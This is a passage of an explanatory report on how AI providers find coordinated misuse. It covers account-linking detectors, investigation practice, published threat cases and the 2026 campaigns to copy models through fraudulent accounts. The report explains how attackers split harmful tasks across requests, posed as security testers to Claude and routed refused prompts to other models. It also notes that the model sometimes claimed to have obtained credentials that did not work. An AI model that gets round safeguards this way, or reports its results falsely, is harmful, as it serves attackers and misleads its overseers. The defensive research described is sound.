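Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early large-scale system for doing this. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. A second model turns the summaries into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and a standard clustering method uses these to group similar summaries. Claude then gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions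 that could identify someone. On invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time.

Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find a network of accounts that sent similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though individual conversations might not have, and Anthropic removed the network. Finding such a network requires tracing a group of conversations back to accounts. Clio's ordinary privacy limits prevent this, so Anthropic restricts which staff can see results that are linked to accounts. Clio also has a minimum group size, so it may miss a campaign that uses only a few accounts.

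A shared topic is weak evidence that the same actor runs a group of accounts. Most people who ask about tax returns in April, for example, have no connection to each other. Clio gives investigators a place to start, but they need other evidence of common control.

### Grouping requests by intent

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no trustworthy account data. The system sees one mixed stream of everyone's requests and tries to recognise the pieces of a divided task by their common purpose. For instance, questions about overloaded circuits and outdated wiring could both serve a plan to burn down a house for the insurance.

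TwinGate uses an ordinary language model to convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its literal meaning, and a specially trained model to produce a second list that represents its likely aim. Training pulled the second model's lists for the pieces of each harmful task towards its list for the complete harmful request, so that pieces with little in common ended up close together. It also pushed harmless requests away from these clusters, without clustering them with one another.

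TwinGate first checks each new request for an earlier one with nearly the same literal meaning and, if it finds one, repeats its decision on that request. This protects harmless questions that many people ask. If it finds none, it compares the new request's likely aim with those of all the requests in its memory and blocks the request if any of them is close enough. The first piece of a task normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with.

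The researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests to train and test TwinGate. It contains about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests, 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split both kinds of task into pieces, so that the harmful ones could not be identified by style alone. The researchers kept a tenth of the tasks for the final test. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and fewer than 0.2% of the harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, by which time the attacker had received one or two answers. A sequential monitor like the one Chen and colleagues proposed for single conversations wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests in the mixed stream, where its window would be filled with other users' requests.

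The system needs little computation per request. On one server with four A100 graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, 99% of them in under 300 milliseconds. At that rate, however, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would block about 290,000 harmless requests a day. Memory is also limited, since a single processor stored only about 6 million requests, roughly an hour of traffic at full speed. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar requests let the system keep only a quarter of the test traffic with little loss, but recognizing an actor who returns after three months would still require a much larger store.

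The TwinGate test used a simulated stream, with harmless requests drawn from general collections of instructions and harmful ones from safety tests. It therefore gives little idea of how often TwinGate would block someone like an electrician, whose honest questions can resemble parts of an arson plan. Even a correct match shows only that two requests may serve the same aim. TwinGate would group requests from two strangers who shared that aim, which is acceptable if the provider only wants to block the next request but misleading if it wants to decide whom to ban.

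### Accounts that ask similar things

Khilar's content study keeps the account labels and tests whether a set of accounts is drifting in the same direction. Like the timing study described below, it is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher.

The set-up assumes that every other way of linking the accounts has failed. Fifty accounts together send about 1,640 questions a week, or 33 each, which is about what an ordinary user sends. The detector looks for these accounts in four steps.

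1. It turns each account's requests into a numerical fingerprint of the topics they cover.
2. It subtracts what the whole service normally asked about during the previous four weeks, which leaves each account's departure from normal.
3. It searches for the set of accounts whose departures most resemble one another.
4. It scores that set and raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all the scores from earlier weeks.

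The comparison in the last step has to use whole past weeks as they happened. Shuffling accounts between weeks to create "normal" weeks would break up the innocent groups that a real week contains, and the detector would then raise an alarm whenever such a group appeared. Thresholds also become less accurate over time. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of later weeks, false alarms occurred in 12% of them.

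Khilar added simulated campaigns to WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and ran the detector on the combined data. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled network address, so people who share a connection count as one account. In the weeks used to develop the method, 94% to 100% of the accounts the detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts. It finds so few because it keeps only the accounts that contribute most to the shared pattern.

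Khilar then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. When campaigns sent questions from a ready-made mathematics collection, three versions of the detector caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of each account's questions were ordinary, a version that compares the direction but not the size of each account's departure still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

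These results depend on the campaign making up a large share of the accounts, which was between 14% and 50% in each test. When the share fell to 2.5% or below, no version was sensitive without raising too many false alarms. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would have a share of 0.05%. Khilar estimates that one version, with the false-alarm rate it showed on whole weeks, would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of that size.

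Innocent groups can also look like a campaign. Students with the same homework deadline send the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar simulated a customer testing a model on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions, from three or ten accounts. The detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying, because it responds to any coordinated shift in topic.

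A simple bound shows why better statistics can't remove this problem. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign turns up in some share of weeks, then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with such a group

Suppose the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, and an innocent group with requests identical to the campaign's appears in 10% of weeks. Any test of the requests flags the campaign and the innocent group at the same rate. To stay within the false alarm limit, the test can flag the innocent group in at most 10% of the weeks when it appears, so it can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

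The method is more useful once other evidence has identified part of a campaign. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added those whose topics moved most closely with theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could set the threshold with hindsight.

### What two timestamps reveal

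In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) uses only the time each request arrived and the time the model finished answering it. A provider that keeps no content under zero data retention still has these times for its direct customers.

Software that uses many accounts at once usually has a fixed number of workers, processes that each send a request, wait for the answer and then send another. A dispatcher decides which account's key each worker uses next. It may go through the keys in order, pick one at random or stay with one until the provider refuses it. The logs don't identify the workers, but the workers leave a pattern in them because each can handle only one request at a time.

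Suppose 8 workers share 40 keys and never pause. Exactly 8 keys are busy at any moment, assuming that no key carries two requests at once, so each key is busy 20% of the time. If 40 unrelated customers were each busy 20% of the time, the number busy at once would also average 8, but it would wander, usually between about 3 and 13. Khilar measures the difference with an occupancy ratio, where variance is a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates:

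occupancy ratio = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each key

A key that is busy 20% of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such keys sum to 6.4. If the keys belong to unrelated customers, the total number of busy keys also has a variance of 6.4, because the variances of independent quantities add, and the ratio is 1. For the 8 workers that never pause, the total is always 8, so its variance and the ratio are both 0.

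Real workers pause between requests, so the total varies a little. If each worker is busy 80% of the time and picks keys at random, the ratio of the total's variance to its mean is about 0.2. A ratio well above 1 means accounts are busy at the same time, as when a tester sends one question to many models at once.

A defender can also calculate the number of workers from the same logs. If each worker takes 4 seconds per request (3 for the answer and 1 for the pause), it sends a quarter of a request per second, so a group of accounts that sends 2 requests a second must have 2 × 4 = 8 workers. The pause is the difficult part to measure. Khilar estimates it from the extra requests that arrive shortly after answers end. In two live tests, the estimated number of workers was within 0.4 of the true number for all ten groups whose workers were always busy. The method fits less well for AI agents,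 which stop to use other tools.

When the dispatcher goes through its list of keys in order, each key starts before the previous one has finished, so neighbouring keys are busy at overlapping times. Keys far apart on the list rarely overlap. Khilar could use these overlaps to reconstruct the order of the list, which exists only in the operator's own software.

### Finding the rest of a group

The main use of the method is to expand a short list of suspects. A content alarm, a shared card or some other evidence first identifies a few accounts, called the seed. The provider then scores every other active account in three ways:

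- whether it tends to be busy when the seed is idle, as happens when workers move between them;
- whether its requests tend to start within a second of an answer ending on the seed, or the reverse;
- whether it tends to be busy at the same time as the seed.

Which score works best depends on the dispatcher, and the provider doesn't know which dispatcher it faces. To choose a score, Khilar hides each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks it highest among all the other accounts.

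The live tests used a small open model behind a gateway, with simulated people, simulated campaigns and one simulated honest company that spread its work over ten keys. Given 20% of a group's accounts as the seed, the method ranked the rest of the group among 742 keys with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. It did about as well among 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts when Khilar added simulated groups to real traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models.

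Those figures apply to four arrangements: picking keys at random, assigning each task to a key by a fixed formula, sending every request through two keys, and the honest company. Groups that kept one key until the provider refused it or a time limit passed scored 0.64 to 0.81. AI agents that kept one key for a whole task scored 0.5, no better than guessing.

In one test, the AUC for random picking was 0.97, yet only 72% of the accounts at the top of the list belonged to the campaign, which leaves about 11 unrelated accounts in a group of 40. The number of unrelated accounts grows with the size of the service. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that catches half of the campaign at this AUC also catches about 0.4% of all other accounts, which is 3 accounts in 700 but 39,000 in 10 million. A large provider would first have to narrow the set of accounts, perhaps to those that use the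 same model heavily in the same hours.

The honest company was the easiest group to complete, with an AUC of 1.00 and no unrelated accounts included. In one test its occupancy ratio was 0.097, compared with 0.096 for a campaign that also picked its keys at random. Because timing can show that accounts share machinery but not what the machinery is used for, Khilar advises against automatic enforcement and recommends starting only from an existing alarm about copying.

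Linking accounts can wrongly flag innocent groups that use separate accounts, such as resellers, teams that share credentials and services that combine many customers' requests. Keys that a company holds under one billing organisation do not cause this confusion, because the provider already knows they belong together.

### Searching without a suspect

A provider would also like to find groups without a seed, by comparing every account with every other. In all three hours of Chutes data examined, this blind search failed to find the simulated groups that went through their keys in order, although Khilar had predicted it would succeed in all three.

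The main obstacle is that any two accounts will, by chance, be busy together slightly more or less often than average. Across thousands of accounts, these small differences add up to a background that hides weak patterns. Watching for longer helps, but the time required doubles when the number of accounts doubles, and quadruples when the pattern is half as strong. By Khilar's estimate from the simulated traffic, finding a strong pattern among 100,000 keys takes about 3.4 hours, and the correction for real traffic makes that 2.8 times longer.

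The search did find a group that nobody had planted, made up of 46 real accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour, almost all to the same model. If the requests had been assigned at random, the counts would have ranged from roughly 160 to 215, so something was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn. Khilar found a second group, of 56 accounts, in another hour, but only after searching again among the busiest accounts alone.

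Nobody outside the service knows what these groups were for, and they may be legitimate on an open platform. Another set of 16 accounts sent 273 requests each. Each account used a different model, and all sent their requests at the same times, which looks like someone comparing models. If innocent groups outnumber campaigns ten to one, about 91% of the groups found by a search that can't tell the two apart will be innocent, and each false positive affects dozens of customers at once.

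Khilar wrote both the simulated campaigns and the detectors, and each hour of real traffic came from a single platform. However, Khilar recorded 68 predictions before running the experiments and published the 16 that failed, including the failed blind search. The expansion results held on data not used in the design, so they are the better-supported half of the study.

### Testing a link by changing the service

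The methods so far rely on observation. A provider can also change something at random for one set of accounts and see whether another set reacts. Because the provider controls the randomization, it doesn't have to guess what normal traffic looks like.

In the timing study, the provider secretly delays the end of a random half of its answers by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends its next request through a different account, a delayed answer makes that request late too. The provider compares the timing of requests that follow delayed answers with those that follow undelayed ones. To judge whether the difference could be luck, it randomly reassigns which answers count as delayed and recalculates the difference, many times over. If none of 1,999 reassignments gives a difference as large as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 2,000.

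This test linked the two halves of several simulated campaigns in about 36 to 40 minutes of traffic. None of 50 groups of simulated ordinary users gave a result below the 1% level. But the test linked the honest company's keys as clearly as it linked the campaigns. The signal is also small, and irregular pauses in a customer's software can mask it. Applying the test to everyone added 76 milliseconds to the average answer, so Khilar recommends it only for accounts already under suspicion.

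The content study proposes a slower experiment to test whether accounts share work. In randomly chosen weeks, the provider throttles a suspected group by limiting how fast its accounts can send requests. It then checks whether other accounts take over the work in those weeks. A 12-week experiment with at least one throttled week and one normal week has 4,094 possible schedules, and the provider can compare the real schedule with the rest.

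Khilar tried this only in simulation. The test gave one false positive in 120 runs without a campaign, close to the intended 1%. When the suspected group included about half of the campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work elsewhere. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output, which helps the provider even without a new link.

Honest teams also move work when an account slows down. Many engineers build in this behavior, called failover, to keep their product running. A simulated team of 20 accounts with failover, half of them under suspicion, triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Throttling also harms customers who are in the suspected group by mistake. By Khilar's estimate for larger populations, that is between 16 and 42 accounts for each detection. A business that gets poor service in random weeks over three months may leave.

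A positive result from either experiment is therefore much better evidence of a connection than of wrongdoing. The provider could ask the customer to explain the shared system and compare the answer with the contracts, sign-up records and requests.

### When nothing connects the accounts

An actor can buy accounts from different sellers, so that the payment and registration details appear to belong to many people. Timing can still help link these accounts, because the same software may run accounts that were bought or stolen separately. But this works only if the programs move between accounts. A program that uses only one account leaves the same record as an honest customer's overnight job, so no timing test can tell the two apart.

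Proxy resellers cause a similar difficulty for methods that read content, because the questions they forward come from real people. If the forwarded traffic follows the same pattern as ordinary users' traffic, the bound on detection applies and no test of the requests alone will reliably find the reseller. Khilar leaves open whether it does. A reseller may mix several people's conversations in one account, for example, which could make the account's topics shift more than a single person's would. Khilar did not simulate resellers in the content study and calls this the study's most important missing experiment.

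TwinGate is designed to work without account data, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that stopping a task split across requests depends on evidence that the same actor sent them. Some of that evidence has to come from outside the requests, which is one reason providers ask some customers to prove who they are.

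## Telling one-off misuse from a sustained campaign

Once a provider has flagged an account or found a group of linked ones, an investigator has to decide whether they belong to a campaign. One-off misuse may need only a refusal, but a campaign can call for dozens of bans, warnings to victims and a report to the authorities. OpenAI (2025) says it examines patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model.

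### From an alert to a decision

Providers describe their investigations only in outline, but a careful one has six steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator saves the flagged requests and answers, with their times, classifier scores and account details, before the retention period ends. The saved record should include the ordinary requests around the flagged ones, because those may explain them. If the harm can wait, this comes before any ban, which would warn the actor.
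2. Widen the search from the first alert. The investigator reads the rest of the account's history, looks for accounts that share payment details, timing or wording with it, and searches the public web for text it produced. Noting the reason for adding each account makes it easier to remove one later if the link proves weak.
3. Build a timeline. Sign-ups, requests, refusals, pauses and outside events go into a single sequence. The age of an account can mislead here. Anthropic traced software for a swarm of attack drones to a group whose accounts dated from late 2025 and early 2026, but the operation itself began only in mid-May 2026.
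4. Test innocent explanations. The investigator asks what a student, a security tester or a reseller would have left in the same records, and looks for details that only one explanation predicts. A professional tester, for instance, should be able to name a client who agreed to the test.
5. State how confident the attribution is, separately for each claim it contains.
6. Decide whether to close the case, keep watching or act. A ban requires evidence that an account broke the rules, but not the name of its owner. Anthropic banned an account whose user was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon, while acknowledging that it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.

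Attribution combines several claims. An investigator may be nearly certain that ten accounts work together, fairly sure which country their users are in, and have little idea who pays them. In intelligence writing, "likely" expresses a probability, while "high confidence" describes the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. Either kind of phrase is useful only if readers can tell which claim it applies to.

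OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI kept its conclusions close to the evidence. The users of a small set of accounts drafted emails for a Hong Kong consultancy, inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China rather than Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. But a genuine consultancy with mainland staff would leave the same traces, and OpenAI said only that the activity was possibly an attempt at recruitment by a foreign adversary. It could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

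### One blocked request

In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research that could have dangerous uses. It also blocked every related exchange, so a system that judged each request separately would have taken no further action. Reviewers investigated further because of the subject and because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

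The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to language models. The researchers had ties to civilian and military institutions in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of their requests. But its developers also used Claude to work on the platform, through grey-market resellers and accounts with false identities, and the zero-retention service did not cover this activity. There, they referred to researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and they built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic therefore seems to have learned much of what it knows about the platform from the developers' activity rather than the researchers'.

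Anthropic banned all the accounts it had associated with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention.

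The operator's return gave investigators more evidence. Before releasing changes, the developers ran a test to check that a prompt Claude normally rejects went to a more permissive model instead. They had Claude write much of this code and described it as a fix for excessive refusals. A company whose customers do legitimate work might build the same thing for that reason, so the code is good evidence of persistence and planning but weaker evidence of a harmful purpose.

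An investigator also has to ask who ran the campaign. The published account supports the claim that one operator made a sustained effort to provide access in places where Anthropic forbids it, but it does not show that dozens of researchers at different institutions shared an aim. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists in its case studies intended harm.

### What marks a campaign

Six features help to identify a campaign, though all of them also have harmless causes.

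Duration is the most obvious sign of a sustained campaign, but it isn't enough on its own, because many honest customers stay for years and a campaign can be short. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. One Russian-speaking criminal actor described by Anthropic attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

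That actor is a better example of repeated attempts at one goal. It tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Different attempts belong together if they serve the same specific goal. Grouping by a goal as broad as "computer intrusion" would link thousands of strangers, but very few of them would be trying to access this unreleased model.

Adaptation after refusals means changing the method but keeping the aim. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report broadly followed the structure of the plan, and OpenAI inferred that the operation had gone ahead without its models. Honest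 users also reword requests after a refusal, so rewording alone is weak evidence.

Shared infrastructure can link an account to others that the provider already knows. Anthropic found an account whose operator logged in through proxies shared with a banned "account farm", a supply of accounts created in bulk. But the account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the proxies linked it only to the reseller. Even when an account is correctly linked to a group, some of its activity may not be part of the campaign. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic associated with the drone team, eight did only ordinary freelance work.

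Division of labour means that separate lines of work feed a common effort. One example is a group of Chinese-speaking operators that Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). In parallel, they tried to break into organisations, surveyed foreign government networks, looked for flaws in security products, developed malware and collected intelligence. They shared tools across these lines of work, and saved records let each session continue where an earlier one had stopped.

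Such a structure used to suggest a team of people, but AI agents now make that inference less reliable. GTG-10007 had a lead agent that divided tasks among many others, and the hacktivist, who appears to have worked alone, also managed agents. To show that several people were involved, investigators need other evidence, such as a manager's instructions or one person handing work to another.

Effects outside the platform show that a plan went beyond the chat. In the Takaichi case, the status report included a rare Japanese hashtag. OpenAI found small quantities of it on several websites from late October, with memes on the report's themes. This is unusually good evidence because outsiders can check it, but it does not show that the campaign succeeded. Most of the posts on X and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, got no reaction, and the most-viewed meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views.

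Investigators often learn about outside effects from reports that operators write for their superiors. Such reports also appear in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which covers accounts that promoted criticism of US policy. These internal reports are good evidence of organisation but poor evidence of results, because the writers want to look effective. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators of a Russian campaign in Latin America asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

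News coverage partly supports one of the Russian operators' claims. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly after Polish media covered it. The coverage confirms that the event took place, but it doesn't by itself show that the operators caused it.

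An ordinary software company could have all six features. It works for years towards one product, rewrites prompts that a model refuses, shares an office network, divides its work among teams and sells the result to the public. The features show that activity is organised and sustained, but an investigator has to establish separately that its aim is prohibited.

### Investigations that began differently

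The grant application came to light because a classifier blocked it. In the case Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the attackers at first avoided notice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the activity in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained. The company investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

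A single automated framework tracked each attack, combined results from different sessions and let work resume after several days. The pace also suggested automation, with thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. (Anthropic's public summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) Legitimate coding agents also work quickly, so a high request rate is not evidence of espionage. In this case, the evidence of wrongdoing was the targets and the stolen data.

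The claim about who was responsible is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's summary says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the operation, and the full report presents this as fact, but neither gives the evidence. Other parts are also inference, including the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude's statements were an unreliable record of what the attackers achieved, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

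OpenAI began its "No Bell" investigation after a lead from Meta. It concerned a single ChatGPT account used to write articles and social media posts for African readers, mostly praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. OpenAI found the account's text on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in several African countries, some of which had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. A provider that has the original text can match it closely to a published copy. One article on a Ghanaian site differed from the ChatGPT version because someone had removed the dashes, which garbled the sentences.

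Many articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched a St Petersburg law student's profile. The account's user also pasted in Russian instructions and said they came from a manager. These details are good evidence of an organised operation, even though OpenAI banned only one account. They do not show who ran it. OpenAI says the account likely originated in Russia, and it knows of the manager only from the user.

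Security companies can also observe attackers without running an AI service. GreyNoise runs honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users, so it can treat every visitor as suspicious. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its decoys that imitated AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions, and GreyNoise identified two campaigns among them.

One of them tested servers for known types of flaw, from 62 addresses in 27 countries. About 99% of these attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which GreyNoise attributes to shared automation, probably a scanning tool called Nuclei. But unrelated people may have run the same tool. GreyNoise thinks the people responsible were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they confirmed flaws in a way that is standard in such research.

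The other campaign began on 28 December and generated 80,469 sessions from two IP addresses in eleven days. It sent harmless messages such as "hi" to at least 73 model endpoints, the web addresses where software reaches a model, apparently to learn which models would answer. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was making a list of targets, mainly because both IP addresses had long been used to exploit known flaws. But both belong to hosting networks, so the earlier attacks may have come from another customer. GreyNoise expects the list to be used in later attacks but does not describe any.

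Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of similar probes of its own decoys, from hundreds of addresses, between February and June 2026. Decoys record attempts well but provide little evidence about who was probing or what they did next.

### Why volume and skill are weak evidence

A high volume of requests does not show that they have a common aim, but a provider can use it to decide which accounts to examine first, since those accounts could do more damage. GreyNoise argues that eighty thousand requests represent an investment, but over eleven days they come to about five a minute, which one simple script could send. The account that proved to be a reseller's relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days because it served many customers. "No Bell", by contrast, involved a single account whose user wrote articles.

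An attack that required several kinds of expertise was once likely to come from a well-funded team. Anthropic now says that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because a model can supply much of the missing expertise. A lone hacktivist, criminals with no state backing and a state espionage operator each sustained attacks on several victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Two of the GTG-10007 operators were undergraduates. Skill is an equally poor test for one-off misuse, because a capable programmer can break the rules once and never return.

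*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined skill in a larger set of cases, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These were some of the accounts banned for this reason, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about their activities to classify them.

The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The score measures how much concern a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The researchers added the components instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still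 receive a substantial score.

Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similar correlation, 0.27, and the median account used 16. Whether people used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool made no detectable difference. The model's actions were more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

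Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than skill does. Orchestration is how an actor connects a model to tools and stored results so that the model can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. Their main example, GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many and several low-risk actors used more.

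The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence against skill. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across all 832 accounts, and the conclusion depends heavily on a close reading of one extreme case. The score may also favour orchestration by design, because an actor who lets a model run an attack inside a network will tend to receive more points for the model's contribution and for impact.

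The study also treats each account as a separate actor, although some people may have held several. Every account in it had already been banned, so it cannot show whether orchestration separates attackers from harmless customers. Many legitimate companies also connect models to tools and let them work for hours. A high risk score does not mean that an actor was persistent either, since someone could do serious damage in a single afternoon.

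### Which cases become public

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical misuse. A case becomes public only if a provider detects it, keeps enough evidence to understand it and judges it worth publishing. Providers are unlikely to detect campaigns that run on privately hosted models, and may lack the evidence to understand those that run under zero data retention.

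If a provider catches careless campaigns more often than careful ones, the campaigns it detects can give a considerably distorted picture of the whole. Suppose there are 1,000 campaigns, half careless and half careful, and the provider catches 40% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. It will catch 200 careless campaigns and 25 careful ones. Someone who read about all 225 would conclude that 89% of campaigns are careless, when the true share is 50%.

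OpenAI's cases often include internal work reports, possibly because operators who paste their plans into ChatGPT are easier to catch than those who keep them elsewhere. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told WXXI News that the Russian operators had used AI to save work and that this helped get them caught.

The mix of countries in published cases needs similar caution. After its February report, OpenAI described influence operations in June that were probably run from China, and others in October that were probably run from Russia and Iran. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, between June and October, the company banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake "sovereignty" index. These countries do run such operations, but an American company's investigators may also look for them more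 often. CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October cases, so readers cannot use that figure to judge their scale.

Selection also affects trends. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. With no change in the true mix of actors, Anthropic could have produced the whole increase by becoming about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. The researchers have some evidence of a real change, since more actors were asking for help with work inside victims' networks, but those requests come from the same selected accounts.

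Anthropic has since adjusted its detection systems to look for the techniques associated with high scores, so those techniques will probably be more common among the next accounts it bans, even if attackers don't change their behaviour.

Investigators get a more representative picture from a broad search than from starting with an alarming case. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable potential for harm, but most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution does not prove that a research effort is part of a weapons campaign.

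## The 2026 campaigns to copy models through fraudulent accounts

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small AI model on a larger model's answers so that it can do much the same work at lower cost. Illicit distillation is the covert, unauthorised version, which involves collecting the larger model's answers in bulk. It is the best-documented example of coordinated use over time, because in February and September 2026 Anthropic published counts of accounts and exchanges (each a request and its answer) and named the laboratories it held responsible. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and holds most of the evidence.

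### Copying, heavy use and testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an association of AI developers, treats distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Outside those cases, companies classify distillation differently. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) counts any attempt to distil Gemini models without permission as a breach of Google's terms. A start-up that openly distilled Gemini without permission, from a paid account in its own name, would breach those terms but would not meet Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation.

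Heavy commercial use can look like copying in the logs. A large retailer's support assistant might send a million requests a day, all opening with the same instructions. But shoppers choose the topics, and the retailer has an account in its own name. Someone running a benchmark sends a fixed set of questions, stops after the last one, and may start again when a new model appears. In Khilar's simulations, benchmark testing set off the content detector as often as copying did.

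The content of the requests may not be enough to identify illicit distillation. Many companies use one model to grade another's answers, which is a normal way to test a product but can also produce training material. The Forum says that every copying method it describes has harmless uses. False identities and hidden routing are therefore better signs of illicit distillation than the content of the requests, but they don't prove it, because students and academics also buy access from proxy resellers.

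### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) described over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories reached it through proxy resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

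In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models.

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to US senators. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala). That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count of 151 million exchanges, so the totals can't be added together. If the June count was complete, at least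 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day up to that date. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have later recognised more of the earlier traffic as Alibaba's.

The table gives Anthropic's figures for the other campaigns.

| Disclosed | Laboratory | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
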